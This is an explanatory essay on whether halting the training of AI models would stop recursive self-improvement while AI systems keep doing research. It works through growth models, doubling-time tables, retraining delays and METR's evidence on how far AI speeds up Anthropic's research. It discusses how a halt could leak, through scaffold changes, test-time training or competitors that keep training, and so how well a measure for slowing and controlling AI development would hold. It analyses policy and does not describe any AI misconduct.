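# Whether a training halt breaks the recursive self-improvement loop if AI research continues

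## What is the self-improvement loop, and what would a training halt stop?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described how a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, and how those machines could do the same. He expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea to this passage.

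Some people define recursive self-improvement more strictly than others. *When AI builds itself*, an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Conitzer describes a working group of researchers in October 2026 who first had to ask whether the term covers a process in which people still supply the hardware or approve each step. The looser definition is enough here. Under that definition, according to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak loops that still involve people are arguably already running. Every definition requires feedback. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the process by whether improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement, regardless of whether any program rewrites its own code. A laboratory where AI writes most of the code has automated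 some of its work, but it has a loop only if the resulting better models improve the next round of research.

A training halt is a rule that stops some or all training of new or stronger models. One argument holds that a halt would break the self-improvement loop even if AI systems kept doing research, because they would remain only as capable as they were when the halt began. They could keep making discoveries but could not get better at making them, and the loop depends on that improvement. The argument has no standard name or acknowledged author, though its main premise appears in recent formal work.

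The question became practical in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The statement does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, identify three claims behind the statement: the companies are close to fully automating AI research, doing so would pose serious risks, and an option to slow down is a good way to address those risks.

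In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that companies must slow down, though not halt training. His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable and proposes speed limits on self-improvement instead. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making future AI more capable. The wait does not restrict training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the offer is absurdly small and wants AI development stopped rather than slowed.

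### One turn of the loop

A current AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for each input. To train a model, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on data, and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the outputs. Running the finished model is called inference, and the weights ordinarily stay fixed while it runs. A model whose weights no longer change is called frozen.

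Training has two stages. Pre-training is the long first run on very large amounts of data, which produces a base model. Post-training is shorter and consists of fine-tuning, which uses selected examples, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a good score on a task.

To do research, a model also needs software around it, called a scaffold or harness. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) includes in the scaffold the prompts, the tools, the stores of memory and skills, and the code that directs the work and determines when it stops. A model that repeatedly acts and observes inside a scaffold is an agent. An AI researcher can be one such agent or several thousand copies of it.

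A turn of the loop begins when the AI researcher proposes a change to the recipe for the next model, such as a different mixture of training data or a different way of adjusting the weights. It then tests the change, usually by training small models with and without it and comparing the results. Experiment compute is the computing used for these tests, as distinct from the computing used to train the final model or serve customers. Changes that pass the tests go into a large training run, which produces a new set of weights. The developer then uses the new model as a researcher, so the next turn starts with a better researcher.

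*No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on how they built a model called 801, describes the cycle as four steps: propose, run, measure and update. The project illustrates the middle steps. The team trained its model on 11.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words) within three months, after two pilot runs that it stopped at 1 trillion and 3 trillion. Agents searched the pilots for faults. They traced one to a penalty in the training code that interacted badly with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and another to synthetic data with too little variety. After 1 trillion tokens of training, the average score over 22 benchmarks was 47.78 in the first pilot, 51.96 in the second and 56.83 in the main run. Getting more capability from the same amount of training is software progress, but the data, recipe and fixes all changed together, so no one can say how much each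 of them, or the agents, contributed.

Raising those scores did not change the weights of the agents that searched for the faults. Proposing and testing ideas adds to a laboratory's knowledge but does not change the AI doing the research. A small model trained for an experiment is ordinarily used only for measurement. The AI doing the research changes when a training run produces better weights and somebody uses them for research.

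The new model also has to be better at research than the old one. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked a commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did this smoothly from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. But the new model was far less capable than the system that trained it, so nobody would use it for the next round of research. Conitzer attributes the gap to the scale of the model he could train with the resources he had.

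Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives the same picture a mathematical form, and his model comes close to supplying the premise of the argument for a halt. Three quantities matter in it. The recursive gain $a$ is how much a rise in AI research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. The closure $\chi$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that survives the development process. The hardening rate $\sigma$ is how fast further improvements get more difficult. Together they give a reproduction number, much like the one in epidemiology:

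$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

A small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles if the reproduction number is above 1, but its effects die away if the number is below 1. The premise concerns $\chi$. Burtsev holds that AI-generated research raises future capability only to the extent that it passes through evaluation, integration, training and deployment into successor systems. If research could feed back only through newly trained successors, a complete halt to training would reduce $\chi$, and therefore the reproduction number, to zero, however good the existing AI researchers were. Burtsev does not draw this conclusion. He studies when feedback becomes self-amplifying, and he chose his parameter values to illustrate different regimes because nobody has measured them yet.

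AI research can improve the AI doing it in at least one other way, through changes to the code around the model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) treats a self-improving system as a pair, frozen weights $W$ and code $C$ that an agent can rewrite. Chen and colleagues note that improvements to the scaffold accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer is lost when the task ends. The distinction between knowledge and researcher is also somewhat unclear. In the 801 project, the agents drew on a shared record of what the teams had tried and why it had failed, and *No Second Run* locates the recursion in that record, outside the weights of any model. So an agent built on a frozen model may improve as a researcher even though the model itself does not.

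### Three forms of halt

A *compute-threshold halt* forbids any training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP (arithmetic operations). The usual rule of thumb is six FLOP per active parameter per token. By that estimate, the 801 run, whose model has 30 billion parameters with about 3 billion active at a time, comes to about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, so it would be allowed under a limit of 10²⁴ but not 10²³. Experiments, pre-training of smaller models, post-training and scaffold work can all continue below the limit, as can all use of existing models. AI researchers lose only the ability to put a proven idea into the biggest run. The best model that fits under a fixed limit can still improve, because software progress gets more out of each FLOP. The rule also has to specify whether a fine-tuned model's total includes the FLOP used to train the model it started from. If it doesn't, a developer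 can keep training the strongest existing model in instalments that each stay under the limit.

A *pre-training halt* forbids new frontier pre-training, meaning any run that builds a new base model to match or surpass the strongest ones, but permits post-training. Developers could still apply reinforcement learning to their existing base models at any scale, run small pre-training experiments, change scaffolds and use their models as before. Post-training, the fastest part of the cycle, would therefore stay legal. *No Second Run* puts the number of trials in a post-training project at tens to hundreds, with each trial measured in GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) and ten GPU-hours as its example. Each trial returns a score that a program can check. A frontier pre-training run takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects have enough compute for only one at full length.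 Its real aim is a base model that will respond well to post-training, which no single score measures. Under this form of halt, the researcher's weights can still change often, but every version descends from an old base model.

An *inference-only halt* is the strictest form: existing models may run, but no weights may change. Most experiments on training methods involve training small models, so the halt would restrict testing ideas as well as using them. It would also ban test-time training, which updates a model's weights while the model is in service and could pass for ordinary use in a casual inspection. Agents could still write code, work on theory, study the inside of existing models, design chips and improve their own scaffolds. They could also prepare data for training that is not yet allowed, since producing data with existing models is inference. The agents in the 801 project produced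 more than 100 billion tokens of verified data for their model. Laboratories could also continue elicitation, which means getting more of a model's existing ability out of it, but only through scaffolds and longer running time, not through the light fine-tuning that elicitation often includes.

Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if model capabilities stay frozen at their mid-2026 level. As an early sign, it cites its Mythos Preview model, which found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one security project. None of the three rules, as defined here, limits the number of chips, so a laboratory could also run more copies of its frozen AI researchers every year.

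### What "breaking the loop" could mean

The strongest reading of "a halt breaks the loop" is that progress stops. This is also the easiest reading to refute, at least for knowledge, because frozen researchers keep making discoveries under all three forms of halt, just as human scientists did for centuries with brains that did not improve from one generation to the next. The claim is more plausible for the ability of the best available model, but only under an inference-only halt and only if changes to the scaffold add little.

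The argument is only that progress would stop accelerating itself during a halt. A discovery made in March, for example, would not make researchers more productive in June. Burtsev stresses that more computing or more staff can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, so rapid progress during a halt would not show that the loop had survived. Showing that would require evidence that improvements were raising the rate of further improvement.

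Feedback can speed up AI progress even when it is too weak to amplify itself. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet feedback shortens the time until AI reaches broad human competence from 24 years to about 21. These figures depend on assumed values, but the mechanism is general. A training halt that let some improvements reach the researchers could therefore end the self-amplification but leave weaker feedback that still speeds up progress.

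A third possibility is that the halt only postpones the acceleration, because discoveries made during it can be used in training once it ends. Suppose an inference-only halt lasts two years, and existing AI models spend that time working out better training methods on paper and building better data. When the halt ends, the first large training run can use all the ideas that prove sound, and the resulting model then starts work as a researcher. The loop would have stopped for two years, but AI capability could be delayed by considerably less.

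## Why would AI researchers that cannot improve produce only limited gains?

Suppose a company's AI systems can do all of its research, and an inference-only halt freezes their weights on the day they start work. If the argument for limited gains is right, the systems will make discoveries quickly at first, then more and more slowly. The argument rests on four claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

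Research gets harder as it succeeds, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express this as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of discovery when the stock of past discoveries grows by 1 per cent and the researchers stay the same. If this elasticity were above 1, knowledge would accelerate by itself and a training halt could not stop it. The best-supported part of the argument is that the elasticity is below 1. Measured values are well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find no acceleration without some further feedback.

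Steady progress therefore needs ever more research labour, which includes the ability and speed of researchers as well as their number. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that the number of researchers grew exponentially over the twentieth century while economic growth stayed roughly constant.

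In an automated laboratory, discoveries would themselves add research labour. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) points out that there is no strong loop while people do most of the research, because better AI does not give a laboratory better people. A halt would put AI researchers in the same position, since their discoveries would no longer make them more capable. But freezing their ability is not enough on its own to limit the gains, because a growing number of researchers can also speed up progress. The world's population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. Forethought attributes that long acceleration to growing numbers of people, who produced more food and also more ideas about producing food. The argument therefore holds only if the number of AI researchers does not grow much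 either, which depends on how many chips and how much power a company can add.

The last claim is that discoveries about training reach the AI researchers only through training. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700. A saving like that helps a laboratory train its next model but does not improve a model that already exists. However, a laboratory can adopt a better prompt, or a better way of dividing work among agents, immediately and without training a new model, so this claim is the easiest of the four to challenge.

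If all of these conditions hold, the AI researchers produce only a first-order gain. They make discoveries, but their ability stays fixed, so there is no further gain from those discoveries making them better researchers.

A toy model in Eth and Davidson's Forethought report starts with one AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Each paper makes AI more efficient, so more researchers can run on the same chips. The first doubling of efficiency takes 2 papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. Because the number of researchers also doubles each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and then about 1.1 months. If the pattern continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months. In a second version, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last. The doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows, which Eth and Davidson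 call a fizzle.

If the laboratory in the first version may not use any of its results on its own researchers, a single researcher has to write the 2, 3 and 4.5 papers needed for the first three doublings, which takes 2, 3 and 4.5 months. The explosion then follows the same timetable as the fizzle, and five doublings take about 26 months instead of 6.

### The growth equation

Economists often describe technological progress with the semi-endogenous growth model. Applied to AI software, it reads:

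$$\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{1-\beta}L^{\lambda}$$

$S$ is the level of software and $L$ is research labour. The exponent $\beta$ sets how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra labour speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The constant $c$ covers everything else, including the computing power available for experiments.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a version of this equation in which AI does all the research and $L$ is proportional to $S$. We can describe a halt by letting labour grow as a power of software instead, $L = S^{\phi}$, where the exponent $\phi$ is the feedback share. If software becomes four times better, the laboratory's research labour quadruples at $\phi = 1$, doubles at $\phi = 0.5$ and stays the same at $\phi = 0$. The published models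 have no such exponent, and nobody has measured it.

Substituting for $L$ and dividing by $S$ gives the growth rate of software:

$$\frac{1}{S}\frac{dS}{dt} = c\,S^{\phi\lambda-\beta}$$

Whether growth accelerates depends on the sign of the exponent $\phi\lambda - \beta$. Without a halt, $\phi$ is 1 and growth accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. With a perfect halt, $\phi$ is 0, so the exponent is $-\beta$ and growth slows for any positive $\beta$, however productive the researchers are. A partial halt, with $\phi$ between 0 and 1, ends acceleration only if $\phi\lambda < \beta$.

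Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition in a different way. They draw AI progress as a graph in which each arrow has an elasticity, and they measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Their core loop runs from algorithms to capabilities and back to new algorithms. Acceleration sustains itself if the strength of this loop, plus the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, exceeds 1. In the notation above, the condition is $\phi\lambda + (1-\beta) > 1$. Because the loop's strength is a product, it is zero if any elasticity in the loop is zero. A perfect training halt sets the elasticity from algorithms to capabilities to zero, so the loop has no strength however good AI has become at research.

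During a halt, $S$ measures what the discoveries would be worth if the laboratory could use them all, which is slightly different from its usual meaning. If $S$ rises 32-fold under a perfect halt, that progress is only theoretical, and the AI in use is the same as on the first day.

The following illustration uses invented values: $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.8$, and a $c$ of about 0.93 per month, so that the first doubling takes one month if labour stays fixed. The time for $n$ doublings is then

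$$t_n = \frac{2^{(\beta-\phi\lambda)n}-1}{c\,(\beta-\phi\lambda)}$$

except where $\phi\lambda$ equals $\beta$, when every doubling takes the same time, $\ln 2 / c$.

| Feedback share φ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Five doublings (32-fold) | Ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no halt) | 0.87 | 2.7 months | 4.0 months |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 3.7 months | 7.5 months |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 6.6 months | 25 months |
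| 0 (perfect halt) | 1.74 | 20 months | 344 months |

With full feedback, software would become infinite after 5.4 months under the equation, but physical limits would slow progress before then, so the equation would stop applying. With no feedback, the frozen researchers achieve about four doublings in the first year, a 17-fold gain, but only a little more than one in the second. The tenth doubling arrives after almost 29 years.

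The rows in between give weaker support for a policy based on this argument. At $\phi = 0.5$, the halt succeeds in the strict sense, because each doubling takes longer than the one before, yet software still improves a thousandfold in about two years. At $\phi = 0.7$, just on the slowing side of the threshold, the same improvement takes under eleven months. Progress does not slow abruptly at the threshold, so a halt that merely crosses it adds only a few months of delay. Most of the delay comes from pushing $\phi$ much closer to zero.

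### How much acceleration is there to end?

In the growth model, the intelligence explosion that Good expected happens only if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report calls this ratio $r$, or "returns to software R&D". It is the number of times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Researchers can estimate it before AI automates anything, by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers.

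The evidence is thin. The most relevant estimate, from the research institute Epoch, is for computer vision, where each doubling of the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their own estimate to between 1 and 4 because training efficiency leaves out gains from scaffolds and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because computing power was growing fast when the historical gains were made, and the chips may have done more than the researchers to make the discoveries possible.

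Davidson and Houlden show each step of a similar calculation. They start from 1.4 and double it to 2.8, because more efficient training also yields more capable models. Scaffolds, prompts and fine-tuning raise it to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute no longer grows, to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy discoveries that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably have worsened by 2030. Their range runs from 0.4 to 3.6. Because there are so many adjustments, and several are admitted guesses, the final figure mostly shows that $r$ could be above or below 1.

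A halt ends acceleration if the feedback share $\phi$ falls below $1/r$. At Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of $r$, this threshold is about 0.83, and even a leaky halt might bring $\phi$ below that. The threshold falls to 0.5 at $r = 2$ and to 0.28 at the top of their range. If $r$ is less than 1, there is no acceleration to end. Forethought puts the chance that software feedback alone would drive acceleration at about 50 per cent, and Davidson and Houlden put it at about 60 per cent.

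Both figures apply to a time when AI does all the research. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough calculation based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models. For acceleration to sustain itself, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the effect since the launch of coding agents has been around 9 per cent and is rising. On this estimate, a halt today would remove feedback that speeds up progress but is not yet strong enough to make the acceleration self-sustaining.

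Suppose instead that the halt comes later and is perfect. Progress then depends on $\beta$ rather than $r$, because $\phi = 0$. Davidson and Houlden's median values correspond to a return to labour of 0.3, a $\beta$ of 0.25 and a first doubling of about 11 days. If these values stayed constant, ten doublings would take about 3 months with full feedback and 9 months with none. Twenty doublings would take about 5.5 months with full feedback and five years with none. A perfect halt makes ten doublings take only three times as long here, compared with 85 times as long in the illustration above, because ideas get harder to find much more slowly.

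The evidence does not settle how limited the gains would be. Historical data give a fairly direct estimate of the ratio $r$ but little information about $\beta$ on its own. Davidson and Houlden's $\beta$ depends on an assumption about how much parallel researchers get in each other's way, and they know of no good evidence on that. If $\beta$ is low, frozen researchers stay productive for a long time. But under any positive $\beta$, the gap between the two cases keeps widening.

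Eth and Davidson warn anyone planning a pause that software could still improve a lot even if progress slows from the start. In their example, $r = 0.7$ and the first doubling takes one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They say this very roughly matches the current yearly growth in AI capacity from all sources, but it would happen when AI could already do all AI research. Their example holds chips fixed but still lets better software speed up research. If a perfect training halt removed that feedback too, the same assumptions would give doublings of 30, 81 and 217 days, an eightfold gain in eleven months. The next doubling would take another year and seven months.

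### Retraining as a temporary halt

Even if no rule halts training, an AI that does research has to wait for a training run before it benefits from its own discoveries about training, so each run is in effect a short halt. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he presents as a rough research note, Davidson examines how that wait affects a software intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, software improvements alone, on fixed hardware, make AI progress faster and faster.

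He begins with a pencil-and-paper argument. On his median assumptions, once AI does all the research, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. The true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. The illustration above, with $\lambda - \beta = 0.2$, also gives five. If the laboratory must also train a new model from scratch in each cycle, doubling the pace of the whole cycle requires finding improvements twice as fast and training in half the time. The laboratory can halve the training time by using one software doubling to train an equally good model with half the computing, instead of a better model with the usual amount. This takes half as long if the chips can share the work. The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five.

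Progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The effect is larger if progress would otherwise have been extremely fast, since the laboratory then needs two doublings where one would have been enough. Davidson assumes that research and training take turns, but in practice they overlap, which would make the delay smaller. In an example from Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, training takes two months and then becomes 30 times more efficient. The laboratory can cut the run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a larger model. When Davidson and Houlden add the same correction to their model, none of their main probabilities changes by more than two percentage points.

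Davidson's spreadsheet gives a much longer delay. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research and has just been trained for 100 days on 10²⁹ FLOP. Half of the training computers then switch to research, while the other half keep training the model with whatever methods the research has produced so far. He records how long capability takes to reach infinity, which he uses to mark the end of the explosion, and compares that with the time it takes in a version where every improvement takes effect at once.

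| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 100 days | First run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion about three times longer when the first run takes 100 days, and about twice as long when it takes 30. The two methods give different results because the spreadsheet assumes that software progress jumps to ten times today's speed while training runs still last as long as they do now. The paper's argument assumes that laboratories shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short by the time progress is that fast. Davidson therefore expects retraining to matter more if automation arrives suddenly. The individual spreadsheet figures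 deserve little weight, because the note's text describes AI as 100 times more productive after 200 days, while the training totals in its table imply 13 times.

A training halt is the limiting case of this delay. The longer a training run takes, the longer research labour stays at its first-day level, and if the run never finishes, the labour never grows. In Davidson's central case, AI researchers of fixed ability double software in 35 days, and each later doubling is slower than the last, as is usual with fixed labour. Davidson argues that retraining cannot block an explosion because a laboratory can use efficiency gains to shorten a run, for example from 100 days to 10. That argument does not apply to a halt, because efficiency gains cannot make a forbidden run legal unless the rule forbids only runs above a certain size.

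The other half of Davidson's comparison, however, counts against the argument. He says the version without retraining applies to better prompting, better tool use, programs that direct agents, cheaper inference and perhaps fine-tuning. These improvements take effect at once, and he thinks large gains from them could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch. A training halt would still allow most of them. They keep $\phi$ above zero in the growth equation. How far above is an empirical question, and experiments with scaffolds and small training runs provide some evidence.

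### Delay, gain and hardening

Burtsev's model helps explain why people can disagree about whether a halt breaks the loop or only delays it. His reproduction number, $\chi a/\sigma$, does not include the delay $\tau$, which is the time an improvement takes to raise research productivity. A self-amplifying loop therefore remains self-amplifying when the delay grows by any finite amount, which agrees with Davidson's conclusion about retraining.

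The delay does limit the speed. If the reproduction number is above 1, a small lead in capability grows exponentially, but however much research the laboratory does, the growth rate cannot exceed

$$\frac{\ln \mathcal{R}_{AI}}{\tau}$$

Each cycle multiplies the lead by at most the reproduction number, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$. With a reproduction number of 2 and Burtsev's assumed delay of half a year, the lead doubles every six months at best. If a halt stretched the delay to three years, the lead would double every three years at best.

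A halt with an end date is thus a long delay, which slows the loop without changing its reproduction number. A permanent halt is better described as reducing $\chi$, and so the reproduction number, to zero. The two descriptions match on any given day of the halt and differ only in what happens when it is lifted.

Burtsev also assumes that each research paradigm has an effective limit, and that improvements get harder without bound as capability approaches it. In his model, the reproduction number therefore falls towards zero near the limit, so a period of self-amplification ends even if nobody intervenes. A new architecture or a theoretical breakthrough can raise the limit and start another such period. During a halt, AI researchers that cannot improve might still find such a breakthrough by working on theory, though a laboratory could not use it to train a model until training resumed.

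His scenarios show the same widening gap as the table of doublings. Feedback that never amplifies itself brings broad human competence forward by only about three years, but it brings a second, much higher level of capability forward by about 22 years, from year 96 to year 74. With moderately strong feedback, which amplifies itself for a while, AI reaches the two levels after about 13 and 25 years. The parameters are assumed, but the scenarios illustrate that comparing progress with and without feedback over a short period understates how much feedback contributes.

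Burtsev extends the model to several developers who learn from each other. Each developer can have a reproduction number below 1 while the group's is above 1, because an improvement at one raises productivity at another and part of the benefit returns to the first. So after a training halt at one company, its frozen AI researchers can still contribute to the self-improvement loop through any competitor that learns of their results and is still allowed to train.

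### What the equation leaves out

Assuming a constant $\phi$ is convenient but probably wrong. Cunningham and colleagues analyse a case in which AI can improve only one of a system's two necessary components. If the system's total compute is the sum of what each component needs, progress on the first stops mattering once it needs little compute, because the second uses nearly all the rest. They call the result a growth spurt. An agent built on a frozen model could behave in the same way. Better scaffolds might raise its research ability substantially at first, then by less and less as the weights become the bottleneck. In that case $\phi$ would start high and drift downwards, and an early measurement would make the halt look less effective than it eventually proved to be.

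Another problem is that the equation includes experiments in $c$, which a strict halt would change. Davidson and Houlden treat experiment compute as a separate input. With their median values, cutting it to a tenth halves the pace of research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. A ban on final runs alone would leave the experiments almost unaffected, but an inference-only halt would stop much of that work. Taken literally, Davidson and Houlden's formula implies that research stops completely when experiment compute reaches zero. That is too strong, because theory and scaffold tests require no training, but it suggests that the $\phi = 0$ row in the illustration overestimates what researchers could achieve under the strictest halt.

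The illustration also holds the number of AI researchers fixed. If a company kept adding chips to run more copies of the AI, so that its research labour grew at a steady rate $n$, software growth would settle at $\lambda n/\beta$ instead of falling towards zero. The extra labour would come from more chips rather than better AI.

Finally, the equation treats ability and numbers as interchangeable. Davidson and Houlden convert every gain in capability into the number of extra copies that would be equally useful, a conversion they call speculative. Cunningham and colleagues consider the returns to intelligence in research poorly understood. Some discoveries may be out of reach for a given model however many copies work on them, just as a large group of average mathematicians might never find a certain proof. Frozen researchers would then exhaust the discoveries within their ability sooner than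 a smooth curve suggests. But if enough copies can make up for what each one lacks, a halt leaves the laboratory with a larger research force than freezing the weights seems to imply.

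## How much could frozen AI researchers still achieve?

If an inference-only halt began tomorrow, laboratories would keep their current AI research systems and could run more copies of them. These systems are weaker than the AI researchers in the growth equation, who do all of a laboratory's research without people. Their first-order gain depends on how much they help now and on whether running more copies could make up for the improvements the halt prevents.

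### How much AI speeds up research today

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data on training, computing and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised, however, if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The blogger thezvi quotes the main measurement in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models have gained points on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

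That interval understates the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and it is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

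METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. If so, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the pace of 1.9. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That speedup from AI would be about 1.2 times if the overall pace were 1.3, and 2.1 times if it were 3.

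A laboratory would keep this multiplier during a halt, but it would apply only to discoveries. METR measured progress while Anthropic was training new models. Under an inference-only halt, the scores would rise only through better scaffolds.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to determine.

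Anthropic has had difficulty stating the size of the speed-up. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version called a figure above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

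The models frozen by a halt would also include some that are stronger than any the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October. These models partly explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. A laboratory that expected a halt would have good reason to finish such a model before it began.

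### Why individual speed-ups look larger

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company as a whole. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, staff using the best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

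People outside the company claim smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* lists a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR warns that even this may be too high. An experiment could in principle settle the matter, but METR (2026) found that many developers would no longer take part in one because they did not want to work without AI. The people AI helped most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speed-up too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

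Another estimate uses the amount of code produced. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if this code is as good and as concise as the old code, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. For example, if coding contributes a third of the value of research, and research output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of that share, then eight times the code gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times the research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The assumption that the new code is as good and as concise is doubtful, since an agent can easily write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

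Even if coding agents doubled each researcher's productivity, the laboratory's progress would not double, because researchers also need computing power for experiments, which the agents do not supply. The same limit would apply to frozen agents, however many a laboratory ran.

### How much research AI does on its own

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and a model can lead work without doing it better or faster than a person would. Staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although they saw "signs of life" in fully autonomous work. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours quoted by thezvi, extrapolates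 from Anthropic's data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research will be almost fully automated by the end of that year, but this is a long extrapolation from a few months of data.

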